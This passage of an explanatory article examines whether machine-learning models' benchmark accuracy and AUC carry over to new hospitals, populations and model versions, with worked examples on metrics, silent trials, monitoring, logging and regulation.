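The line fit the results closely for some shifts. It explained 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models when the new test was a careful remake of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. For satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4% of the variation among 162 models, even though the new score was accuracy in the worst-scoring region. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) notes that several earlier benchmarks had shown the same pattern.

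The link between test scores and accuracy on new data was weaker for wildlife photographs from new cameras, and it broke down for the one medical data set, tissue slides from breast cancer patients at different hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the original hospitals scored between about 50%, the same as a coin toss, and 95% on slides from a new one. So the best evidence that rankings carry over comes mostly from photographs of everyday objects, and a hospital can't assume it applies to pathology.

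Miller and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to suggest when to expect a line. In it, the two classes are round clouds of points in d dimensions. The shift moves the clouds closer together or makes them wider, and pushes them in a random direction. A linear classifier measures position along only one direction, and when d is large, a random push is almost at right angles to it. The shift therefore reduces every classifier's accuracy in nearly the same way, and departures from the line shrink in proportion to 1/√d. The proof assumes that the shift doesn't depend on the models, and the line can disappear if somebody who knows the models chooses the shift.

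### Best on average, worst on a selected subset

Researchers at MIT deliberately made such a choice to see what a high average might hide. MIT EECS's article on the work, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". It also reports that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another.

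The claim comes from *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). For its chest X-ray experiment, the researchers trained 1,800 models on four public collections to detect whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth collection, which came from a single institution. Across all the images, accuracy on the original data and accuracy at the new institution had a correlation of 0.85, consistent with the linear pattern.

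The researchers then used a program to search for images that would reverse this relation. It gave each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusted the weights step by step to make the correlation as negative as possible, with a penalty for selecting too many or too few images. For comparison, they selected random images and the images the models most often got wrong.

| Images selected | Correlation, chosen to reverse it | Correlation, random | Correlation, hardest |
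|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −0.99 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
| 40,000 | −0.97 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| All 71,433 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The "75%" refers to the 55,000 images (77% of the total), the largest subset the researchers tried that still had a clearly negative correlation. (Elsewhere the paper gives −0.60.) A correlation of this size means that better models tended to do worse on these images, but with many exceptions, so the best model didn't necessarily come last. With 40,000 images (56%), the reversal was nearly complete.

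The selection of test images can by itself reverse which of two models scores higher. Suppose two models read 100 images. Both are right on 65, both are wrong on 10, only model A is right on 15, and only model B is right on 10. A has 80% accuracy to B's 75%. If somebody removes the 15 images that only A got right, B leads by 88% to 76% on the remaining 85. This would happen even if both models made their mistakes at random.

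To guard against such flukes, Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to choose the images, another 20% to tune the method, and the last 20% to calculate the correlations. If the models' mistakes were purely random, images that made one set of models look bad would not do the same to another set. The reversal persisted, so the better models must have shared some weaknesses that the worse models had to a lesser degree. The reversal was weaker but still appeared when the models in the final test had different designs from those used to choose the images.

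But the researchers chose images for which they already knew both the diagnosis and the models' answers, and held back no patients to test whether the same kinds of patient would cause trouble in a new sample. The selected images differed from the rest in recorded characteristics such as sex, race and the presence of medical devices. One category of lung-lining abnormality appeared in 68% of them, compared with 61% of all images. A doctor could not use differences this small to identify which patients to worry about.

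The share of images also overstates how many patients the choice of model affects. In the example, A and B give the same answer on 75 of the 85 remaining images, and B is better on only 10. Images that all the models get right, or all get wrong, enlarge the subset without changing the models' ranking. Salaudeen and colleagues do not say how many of the 55,000 images are like this, so the result doesn't show that the best model was worst for three patients in four.

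The experiment shows that a high correlation over all patients can coexist with systematic failures for some of them. The published abstract is more cautious than the press account. In it, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the positive correlation "can be an artifact" of averaging over different kinds of case. The share also varied between data sets, from 6% for sketches of objects to 77% for the chest X-rays.

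The reversal may come from shortcuts, such as an X-ray model's use of a hospital's markers, but it may also have other causes. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with many irrelevant features can also make models that do better on the original data do worse on shifted data. The reversal did not appear in general models for images and text that had not been fitted to the four X-ray collections. For these models, the correlation on the selected images was 0.94. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of robustness, since the models' training data may have included these public images.

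### Equal scores, different behaviour

Models with the same test score can also behave differently in use. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a method of building models underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Two of these models may differ only in the random seed used to train them.

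Suppose that in a hospital's stored X-rays, a shadow on the lung and a metal token in the corner always appear together. A model computes

score = w × shadow + (1 − w) × token

where shadow and token are 1 if present and 0 if absent, and it flags scores above 0.5. Every value of w gives the same answers on the stored images, so no test on them can tell w = 0.8 from w = 0.2. At a hospital without tokens, patients with a shadow get a score of w. The first model flags all of them and the second flags none.

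Underspecification differs from the problem in the two-hospital pneumonia data, where recognizing the hospital did improve the predictions. Training on those data pushes every network towards that shortcut, so networks built the same way would probably fail the same way. With underspecification, a good model may exist and score as high as the bad ones, but the developer has no way to pick it out.

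D'Amour and colleagues looked for such differences with stress tests, which check particular behaviour that the ordinary test leaves out. They compared models across subgroups, on data from changed conditions, and on pairs of inputs that differed in one respect. In all the areas they studied, including medical imaging, language and predictions from health records, models with equivalent ordinary scores scored differently on the stress tests. These differences between models matter more than the average drop in score, because a general drop could simply mean that the stress test was harder.

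The tissue slides may be an example, since models with the same 95% accuracy performed very differently at a new hospital. Random starting numbers can't fully explain this, because the large differences remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each type of model over ten runs. Where the points lie almost exactly on a line, as with the remade photograph collection, models with equal scores can differ much less in overall accuracy.

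An unchanged score is therefore weaker reassurance than it seems for an organization that refits its model every year, because the new version may have a different value of w.

### From accuracy to outcomes

All these counts come from comparing one set of predictions with another, and a change in AUC does not measure whether patients did better. Only three of the 83 studies in the radiology review collected any data prospectively (after the researchers had planned the study).

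Randomized trials can show whether test scores carry over, but how many trials count as successes depends on the outcome chosen. MASAI is a clear success if the outcome is cancers found at screening, but it leaves open the effect on interval cancers and deaths. The randomized trials of sepsis alerts in Cleveland and of school warning systems also give much better evidence about early steps, such as faster antibiotics and better attendance, than about survival or graduation.

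Three trials in different fields can't show how often an accurate tool improves outcomes, but they give little reason to expect a close link between accuracy and outcomes. The sepsis model that helped in Cleveland had scored poorly at Michigan.

### What the record leaves out

Many developers never publish an external test. *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning in medical imaging*, a review of 503 studies, found that many relied only on internal data. The 86 models in the count by Yu and colleagues are therefore a selected group, and publication bias may also have affected which models were included.

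The bias could run in either direction. Suppose researchers test 200 models externally and 120 of them (60%) lose at least 0.05 of AUC. If they publish half of these bad results and 80% of the good ones, readers will see 60 bad results and 64 good ones. The published share of bad results will then be 48%, close to the 49% in the radiology review. But if outside teams and journals prefer striking failures and the publication rates are reversed, a true share of 37% would also produce a published share of 48%. Readers can't tell from the published results alone which true share is right.

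Failures at named companies are especially hard to count. A lender has little reason to announce that its model misjudged borrowers, and outsiders can't rerun the model without the lender's data. Upstart's difficulties are public because the company reports to shareholders, and Earnest's are public because a state attorney general investigated. Hospitals can test a vendor's product on their own patients, as Michigan did, but many don't have the research staff to do so. Published tests may therefore come mostly from large academic centres, whose patients and equipment are not typical.

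The failures that become public are retold many times. Writers still cite the 1990s pneumonia model that would have given asthmatics low priority for care, although no hospital is known to have harmed a patient with it. A reader who sees the same few examples in dozens of articles could easily mistake them for dozens of failures. Writers rarely devote an article to a model whose AUC falls by only 0.02 at a second hospital.

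## Tests that come closer to real use

A model's test scores may hold up in some places but not in others, so anyone who approves a model needs more evidence than a single AUC. A better measure may supply some of that evidence, but the rest has to come from testing the model under conditions closer to real use and checking it after launch.

### The dispute over AUC

*The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) argues that government agencies rely on AUC to justify tools that it can't justify. Its main example is PATTERN, which the US Department of Justice uses to estimate how likely federal prisoners are to be arrested again or returned to custody after release. PATTERN's output affects which resources prisoners can use and whether they can earn credits towards earlier release.

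The department's 2019 report called PATTERN "15% more predictive" than other tools because its AUCs were about 15% higher than the other tools' average. A percentage increase in AUC has no clear meaning, since random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, not zero. An increase from 0.68 to 0.78 counts as 15% by this method, but it reduces the share of wrongly ordered pairs by almost a third, from 32% to 22%.

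A 2020 report was also wrong to call the tool racially neutral on the grounds that its AUC was nearly equal for different racial groups. If the tool doubled every predicted risk in one group, the AUC within that group would stay the same, but more of its members would be classified as high-risk.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues also show that the model with the higher AUC can be less accurate. In this example from their paper, two models rank ten people, and 1 marks a true case.

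| | Outcomes, from lowest to highest predicted risk | AUC | Accuracy at best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 | 0.88 | 80% |
| Model B | 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 | 0.84 | 90% |

Baker, Bosch and colleagues (2024), in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, reply that AUC is not the problem. Accuracy is a poor standard to judge it by, they write, because accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad and depends on how common true cases are. Most of the other complaints would apply to any measure that people used alone. Wisconsin's dropout warnings, for instance, would have been no more effective if their developers had reported a different score. (Two of the paper's five authors disclose that they have helped to develop dropout models that schools use at scale.)

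In their reply, Baker and colleagues concede that no fixed AUC value, such as 0.7, is "good enough" everywhere, and that nobody should choose a model by AUC alone. They defend it as one measure among several, particularly when the threshold may change later, because a model that ranks people well over a range of thresholds is then a safer choice than one that does well at a single threshold. For users who know the range they might need, they recommend partial AUC, which covers only that part of the curve.

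Each paper also makes a doubtful claim. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues infer from PATTERN's AUC of 0.77 to 0.78 for violent reoffending that its score probably misclassifies about 7.5% of people. Their formula assumes that every way of making a given number of mistakes is equally likely, but real models make most of their mistakes near the threshold. About 15% of the people in the sample were rearrested for suspected violence. If the scores of those who were and weren't rearrested follow two bell curves of equal width, the best threshold for an AUC of 0.77 gives an error rate of about 14%, hardly better than the 15% from flagging nobody.

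The redesigned Epic sepsis model had a much lower AUC among patients admitted through the emergency department than across all encounters, because admitted patients are harder to tell apart. This difference counts against Baker and colleagues' claim that AUC values can be "safely compared" between data sets.

AUC leaves out thresholds, the consequences of errors and calibration however carefully people use it, so the objections about these concern the metric itself. The objections to fixed cut-offs and to the "15% more predictive" claim concern how people use AUC, and switching to accuracy or F1 would not remove them. The neutrality claim involves both the metric and its use, since equal accuracy in two groups wouldn't prove neutrality either.

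### Putting a price on errors

Net benefit is a measure that includes the costs of errors. It counts the true cases a model catches and subtracts the false alarms, at an exchange rate that the user sets:

net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of people and t is the threshold probability, the risk at which the user thinks acting and not acting are equally good. A doctor who sets t at 10% would accept nine false alarms to catch one more true case, so each false alarm has a ninth of the weight of a true case caught. At 20%, it has a quarter of the weight.

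The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 people for the earlier example model, which had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both a clinic and the general population. Flagging nobody always has a net benefit of 0.

| | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Use the model, t = 10% | 171.1 | 7.1 |
| Flag everybody, t = 10% | 111.1 | −88.9 |
| Use the model, t = 20% | 160.0 | −6.5 |
| Flag everybody, t = 20% | 0.0 | −225.0 |

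The figure of 7.1 is 18 hits minus 98 / 9 for the false alarms, so the model is worth as much as one that finds about seven true cases and never raises a false alarm. If each false alarm cancels out a quarter of a hit, the model does more harm than good in the general population.

Net benefit can also be used to choose between the two models that ranked ten people. Suppose a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. Model B can catch all five true cases with one false alarm, which scores 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, while Model A can score at most 4. If a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss, Model A can catch three true cases with no false alarms and score 3, while Model B can score only 5 − 3 = 2. Model B's higher accuracy should decide the choice only for someone who thinks the two errors are about equally bad.

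The main difficulty is agreeing on the exchange rate between hits and false alarms. A patient and a hospital manager may value a false alarm very differently, but any choice of threshold implies an exchange rate, even if nobody states it. Net benefit also counts every hit equally, so a tutoring programme would get full credit for finding students it can't help.

Prevalence may be uncertain too. At a t of 10%, the model in the table does more good than harm only where prevalence is above about 1.2%, and a hospital may not know which side of that line it is on. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* proposes a score for this situation. The user fixes the relative cost of errors and gives a lowest and a highest plausible prevalence. The method uses Bayes' theorem to adjust the model's probabilities to each prevalence in the range, then averages the net benefit:

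score = average of net benefit(π), with ln[π / (1 − π)] spread evenly between the two limits

π is the prevalence. Spreading the average evenly over the logarithm of the odds means that a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 has about half its weight below 1 in 1,000. (The paper's version of net benefit adds credit for true negatives instead of subtracting false alarms. At a given prevalence and exchange rate, that changes every model's total by the same amount.) The score penalizes poor calibration, but only over the range of probabilities where it could change a decision.

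The paper applies this approach to predictions of death in intensive care. The model's AUC was higher for African American patients than for white patients, but its probabilities were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for white patients. When the researchers compared the two groups at equal death rates, accuracy was consistently lower for African American patients. They used a small public sample and warn that it can't support general conclusions about the model.

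The score assumes that only prevalence changes, which isn't true when an X-ray model is used on images from a new scanner. It also holds the cost of errors fixed, because varying both gives formulas that the researchers consider too opaque for practical use.

### Local and difficult cases

Even a better measure is misleading if it is computed on the wrong patients, so a hospital can also change its test data. Full external validation may need thousands of labelled images. Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues tried a much smaller test in *The Challenge Dataset*, in 2022 at Trillium Health Partners, a community health system in Ontario. They tested a company's chest X-ray software, which sorts images into normal and abnormal so that radiologists can read the abnormal ones first.

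The test set had 410 images. The first 250 were the most recent eligible X-rays, and the other 160 were cases the researchers thought might cause trouble, such as poor-quality images, urgent findings, rare conditions, and collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain.

| | Developer's figure | 250 recent local X-rays | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95.9% | 75.2% | 66.8–82.4% |
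| Specificity | 93.4% | 82.9% | 75.1–89.1% |

Both figures fell, so the software was worse at telling abnormal images from normal ones. A badly placed threshold would have lowered one and raised the other. However, the software looks for only ten kinds of abnormality in the lungs and chest cavity, so some of its misses may be images that a radiologist's report called abnormal for other reasons, such as a change in the bones.

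On the images with urgent, rare or single findings, sensitivity was only 50% to 52.5%. Three other models, which the researchers had trained on public collections, had similar trouble. All four missed an obvious case of air trapped in the centre of the chest, which can mean the patient needs emergency surgery. However, the company's software caught a very small collapsed lung that two of the others missed.

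These percentages are rough because some groups had only 20 images. They also don't estimate how often the software would miss something in ordinary work, since the researchers deliberately chose difficult images. The difficult cases were all abnormal except for some poor-quality normal X-rays, so they show little about false alarms.

The sample size depends on how large a drop in performance the hospital wants to detect. If the developer reports 95% sensitivity and that figure is right, about 68 abnormal images give an 80% chance of showing that sensitivity is above 85%, and 19 give the same chance of showing that it is above 70%. At Trillium, which takes about 40,000 such images a year, radiologists could have collected over 80% of the set in six months by marking suitable cases as they worked, though someone would still have had to label the images.

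Testing on cases from a later period can also reveal missing inputs, which an AUC from an earlier year would not show. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used a large American telephone health survey to predict heart disease. The 2024 version of the survey had dropped its questions on high blood pressure and cholesterol, two of the strongest predictors, so a model built on the older questions could not have run on it unchanged.

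### Stability checks and a simulated AUC of 0.96

*RISED* is mainly a set of checks to run on a finished model before launch. They test whether its decisions stay the same when the inputs or the threshold change slightly, whether it works equally well for different groups, and whether it runs fast enough. In one of the paper's examples, a model with an AUC of 0.961 failed two of the stability checks.

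The 10,000 patients in this example are simulated. The researchers calculated each patient's outcome from the model's own inputs and added random noise. As they acknowledge, the high AUC therefore shows only that the model recovered a formula. The example can illustrate the checks, but it isn't evidence about any real medical model.

In the first failed check, Bellibatlu and colleagues added random noise to the inputs or raised everyone's age by 5% or 6%. On average, 6.4% of decisions changed, above their limit of 5%. The strongest noise changed 10.1% of decisions and one of the age increases changed only 2.5%, so the result depends on which disturbances are chosen. Random noise is also a crude stand-in for a hospital changing its units or diagnosis codes.

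For the second check, they moved the threshold from 0.5 to values between 0.1 and 0.9. The largest change affected 19.9% of decisions, exceeding their limit of 10%. But few hospitals would move a threshold from 0.5 to 0.1, and a shift of 0.05 changed only about 2% of decisions. Even a perfectly calibrated model can fail this check. If 12% of patients are true cases, many of its predictions will lie between 10% and 50%, and moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 will change all of those decisions.

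The results on real data are more informative. For 9,747 adults in a 2024 national health survey, a model predicted heart disease or a past heart attack with an AUC of 0.836. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest AUC was 0.328, or 0.221 after excluding groups with fewer than 30 people in the test set. Some gap is expected because the groups included age bands. Age helps predict heart disease, so people of similar age are harder to rank. Chance also tends to inflate the largest gap among many small groups. A gap of 0.221 is a good reason to look closer, but it doesn't by itself show that the model is unfair.

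On another of the real data sets, a model predicted diagnosed diabetes with an AUC of 0.964. Its inputs included HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar that doctors use to diagnose the disease, so it had little left to predict. A clinic that hadn't yet ordered the test couldn't use the model in the same way.

### Silent trials and pilots

Silent trials run a model on live cases without showing anyone its output. The redesigned sepsis model and Google's mammography software both went through one. Unlike tests on stored records, these trials show whether the data arrive in time and in the expected form, and how many alerts the model would send each day.

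The main drawback is the time required. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs around 250 true cases. If it sees 100 patients a day and 2% have the condition, that takes about four months, plus the time outcomes take to appear. But a poor result may keep the hospital from launching a model that performs badly there. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a model for severe bleeding after childbirth whose AUC was only 0.60 on 87,662 deliveries from outside its development data. Refitting the model to local data raised its AUC to 0.75 before anyone used it for patients.

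A silent trial can't show how staff would respond to the model. Finding that out requires a pilot or, better, a randomized trial like the Swedish one in breast screening.

Amsterdam piloted Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications to investigate for possible fraud or error. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation of the project in 2025. In tests on past cases, the model wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others. The developers reweighted the training data, which reduced the bias. But when the city tried the reweighted model on new applications in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city abandoned it.

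One possible reason is that the past cases came from investigations and so covered mainly people already under suspicion, while the pilot covered new applicants in general. Correcting a bias in the first group may not correct it in the second. A pilot also exposes real people to the model's mistakes, so it makes sense only after safer tests have found no serious problem.

### Watching for decline without knowing the answers

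The simplest check after launch is to compare predictions with outcomes, but some outcomes, such as loan defaults, come too late. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the model's own output to estimate any loss of accuracy before those outcomes are known.

The method starts with labelled cases that weren't used to build the model. For each case it records several signs of confidence, such as the highest probability the model gave to any answer and the gap between its top two answers. A logistic regression is then fitted to predict from these signs whether the answer was right. The regression estimates the probability that each answer on new, unlabelled cases is correct, and the average of these probabilities is the estimated accuracy. A statistical test compares this with the estimate for the original test set. If the test shows that accuracy hasn't dropped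 by more than an agreed margin, the result is "suitable". Otherwise it is "inconclusive".

Pouget and colleagues tried this nearly 29,000 times on a collection of satellite images, with the margin set at zero. The filter never classified the model as suitable in the about 8,400 experiments where true accuracy had fallen by more than 3 percentage points. It did so in over 80% of those where accuracy had risen by more than 3 points. The experiments reused the same 46 groups of new images and three versions of one model in different combinations, so the evidence is narrower than it would be from 29,000 independent trials.

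The method depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong. An X-ray model that relies on a hospital's metal token might be confidently wrong at a new hospital, and the filter could then miss the problem. To guard against this, Pouget and colleagues suggest labelling a small sample of new cases from time to time and correcting the margin:

new margin = margin + (overestimate on test data) − (overestimate on new data)

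Suppose a lender tolerates a loss of 10 points of accuracy. The filter estimates an accuracy of 85% on the test data, where the true figure is 80%, and 80% on the new data, where the true figure is 68%. The estimated loss is 5 points, so the model passes the check even though the real loss is 12. To correct the margin, the lender adds the filter's 5-point overestimate on the test data and subtracts its 12-point overestimate on the new data, which gives 10 + 5 − 12 = 3 points. The estimated loss of 5 points exceeds this margin, so the model now fails.

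Even with this correction, the filter covers only changes in the inputs and isn't designed for changes in prevalence. It also measures average accuracy, so it can't rule out disastrous mistakes in rare cases.

### Keeping a record of each prediction

Some failures become visible only when a hospital records the data a model had at the time of each prediction. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) presents MedLog, a standard format for such records. Each record contains the model's version, inputs and output, and later also the staff's actions and the patient's outcome.

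An intensive care unit in Bern tested BEACON, a model that warns of failing circulation or breathing. Staff had noticed many alarms just after patients arrived, and the records of 212 patients confirmed that 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour. These early alarms were about as common in patients who stayed stable as in those who later deteriorated, and doctors were already watching new arrivals closely, so the unit stopped sending alarms during that hour.

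The records also showed that predicted risk fell as the time since a patient's last laboratory test grew from under 2 hours to over 22 hours, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Nobody at the bedside had noticed this. Doctors tend to order fewer tests for patients who seem stable, so the model may have learned to associate old results with lower risk. Or patients with old results may have had less visible warning signs, which would have made their decline harder to predict in any case. Either way, the model gave less warning about patients whom staff were testing less often.

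In New York, MedLog records showed that predictions of whether patients would keep their appointments got worse during severe weather. In Bern, laboratory testing increased after BEACON's alerts, so the model's warnings affected the data it received next.

Such records take up storage and contain sensitive information. Noori and colleagues propose keeping full details only for a sample of cases or for risky ones, and deleting records on a schedule. Linking a prediction to its outcome is harder than recording the prediction, because the outcome may appear weeks later in another system and have several causes.

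### Updates to a model already in use

A model can change even when the patients and equipment don't. University Hospitals in Cleveland uses software that measures calcium in the heart's arteries, a sign of heart disease, on CT scans taken to look for lung cancer. Carey reports in *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery* that the vendor replaced version 1.3 with version 1.4 and advertised better performance. Radiologists noticed a difference, and the hospital ran both versions on scans of 110 patients from November 2025.

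The new version recognized eight of ten stents, the small tubes that hold an artery open, while the old version had recognized none. But in patients without stents, the average calcium score fell from 452.7 to 288.5. Eighteen patients moved from the moderate category to the minimal one, and another moved from severe to minimal, so a doctor might treat some of these patients less actively.

The radiologists preferred the old version in most cases, which suggests that the new scores were too low, though Carey doesn't report a comparison with calcium scores measured by hand. AUC might have stayed the same, since lower scores can leave the patients in the same order.

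Running both versions on the same scans takes little effort and can show that something has changed without outcome data. It works best before the switch. After switching, the Cleveland hospital couldn't automatically go back to the old version and had to raise the matter with the vendor.

### What official rules require

The vendor made this update under a US Food and Drug Administration scheme that lets a company get planned changes approved in advance, without a new review for each one. This speeds up improvements but leaves hospitals to find out how an update affects their own patients.

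The EU AI Act of 2024 classes software that scores individuals' creditworthiness and many medical systems as high-risk. Before selling such systems, companies must show that the systems meet the law's requirements. They must also design them so that people can oversee them, state their accuracy in the instructions, build in automatic logging and monitor performance after sale. As Bellibatlu and colleagues point out, the Act doesn't specify which measures to use or what values are acceptable.

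A 2024 US rule requires decision-support software in health records to show clinicians its inputs, its logic and its performance in subgroups. A company might report this performance as an AUC for each subgroup. The hospital would still have to choose a threshold, decide how many false alarms it would accept to find one more patient, and count how many false alarms its staff would have to answer.
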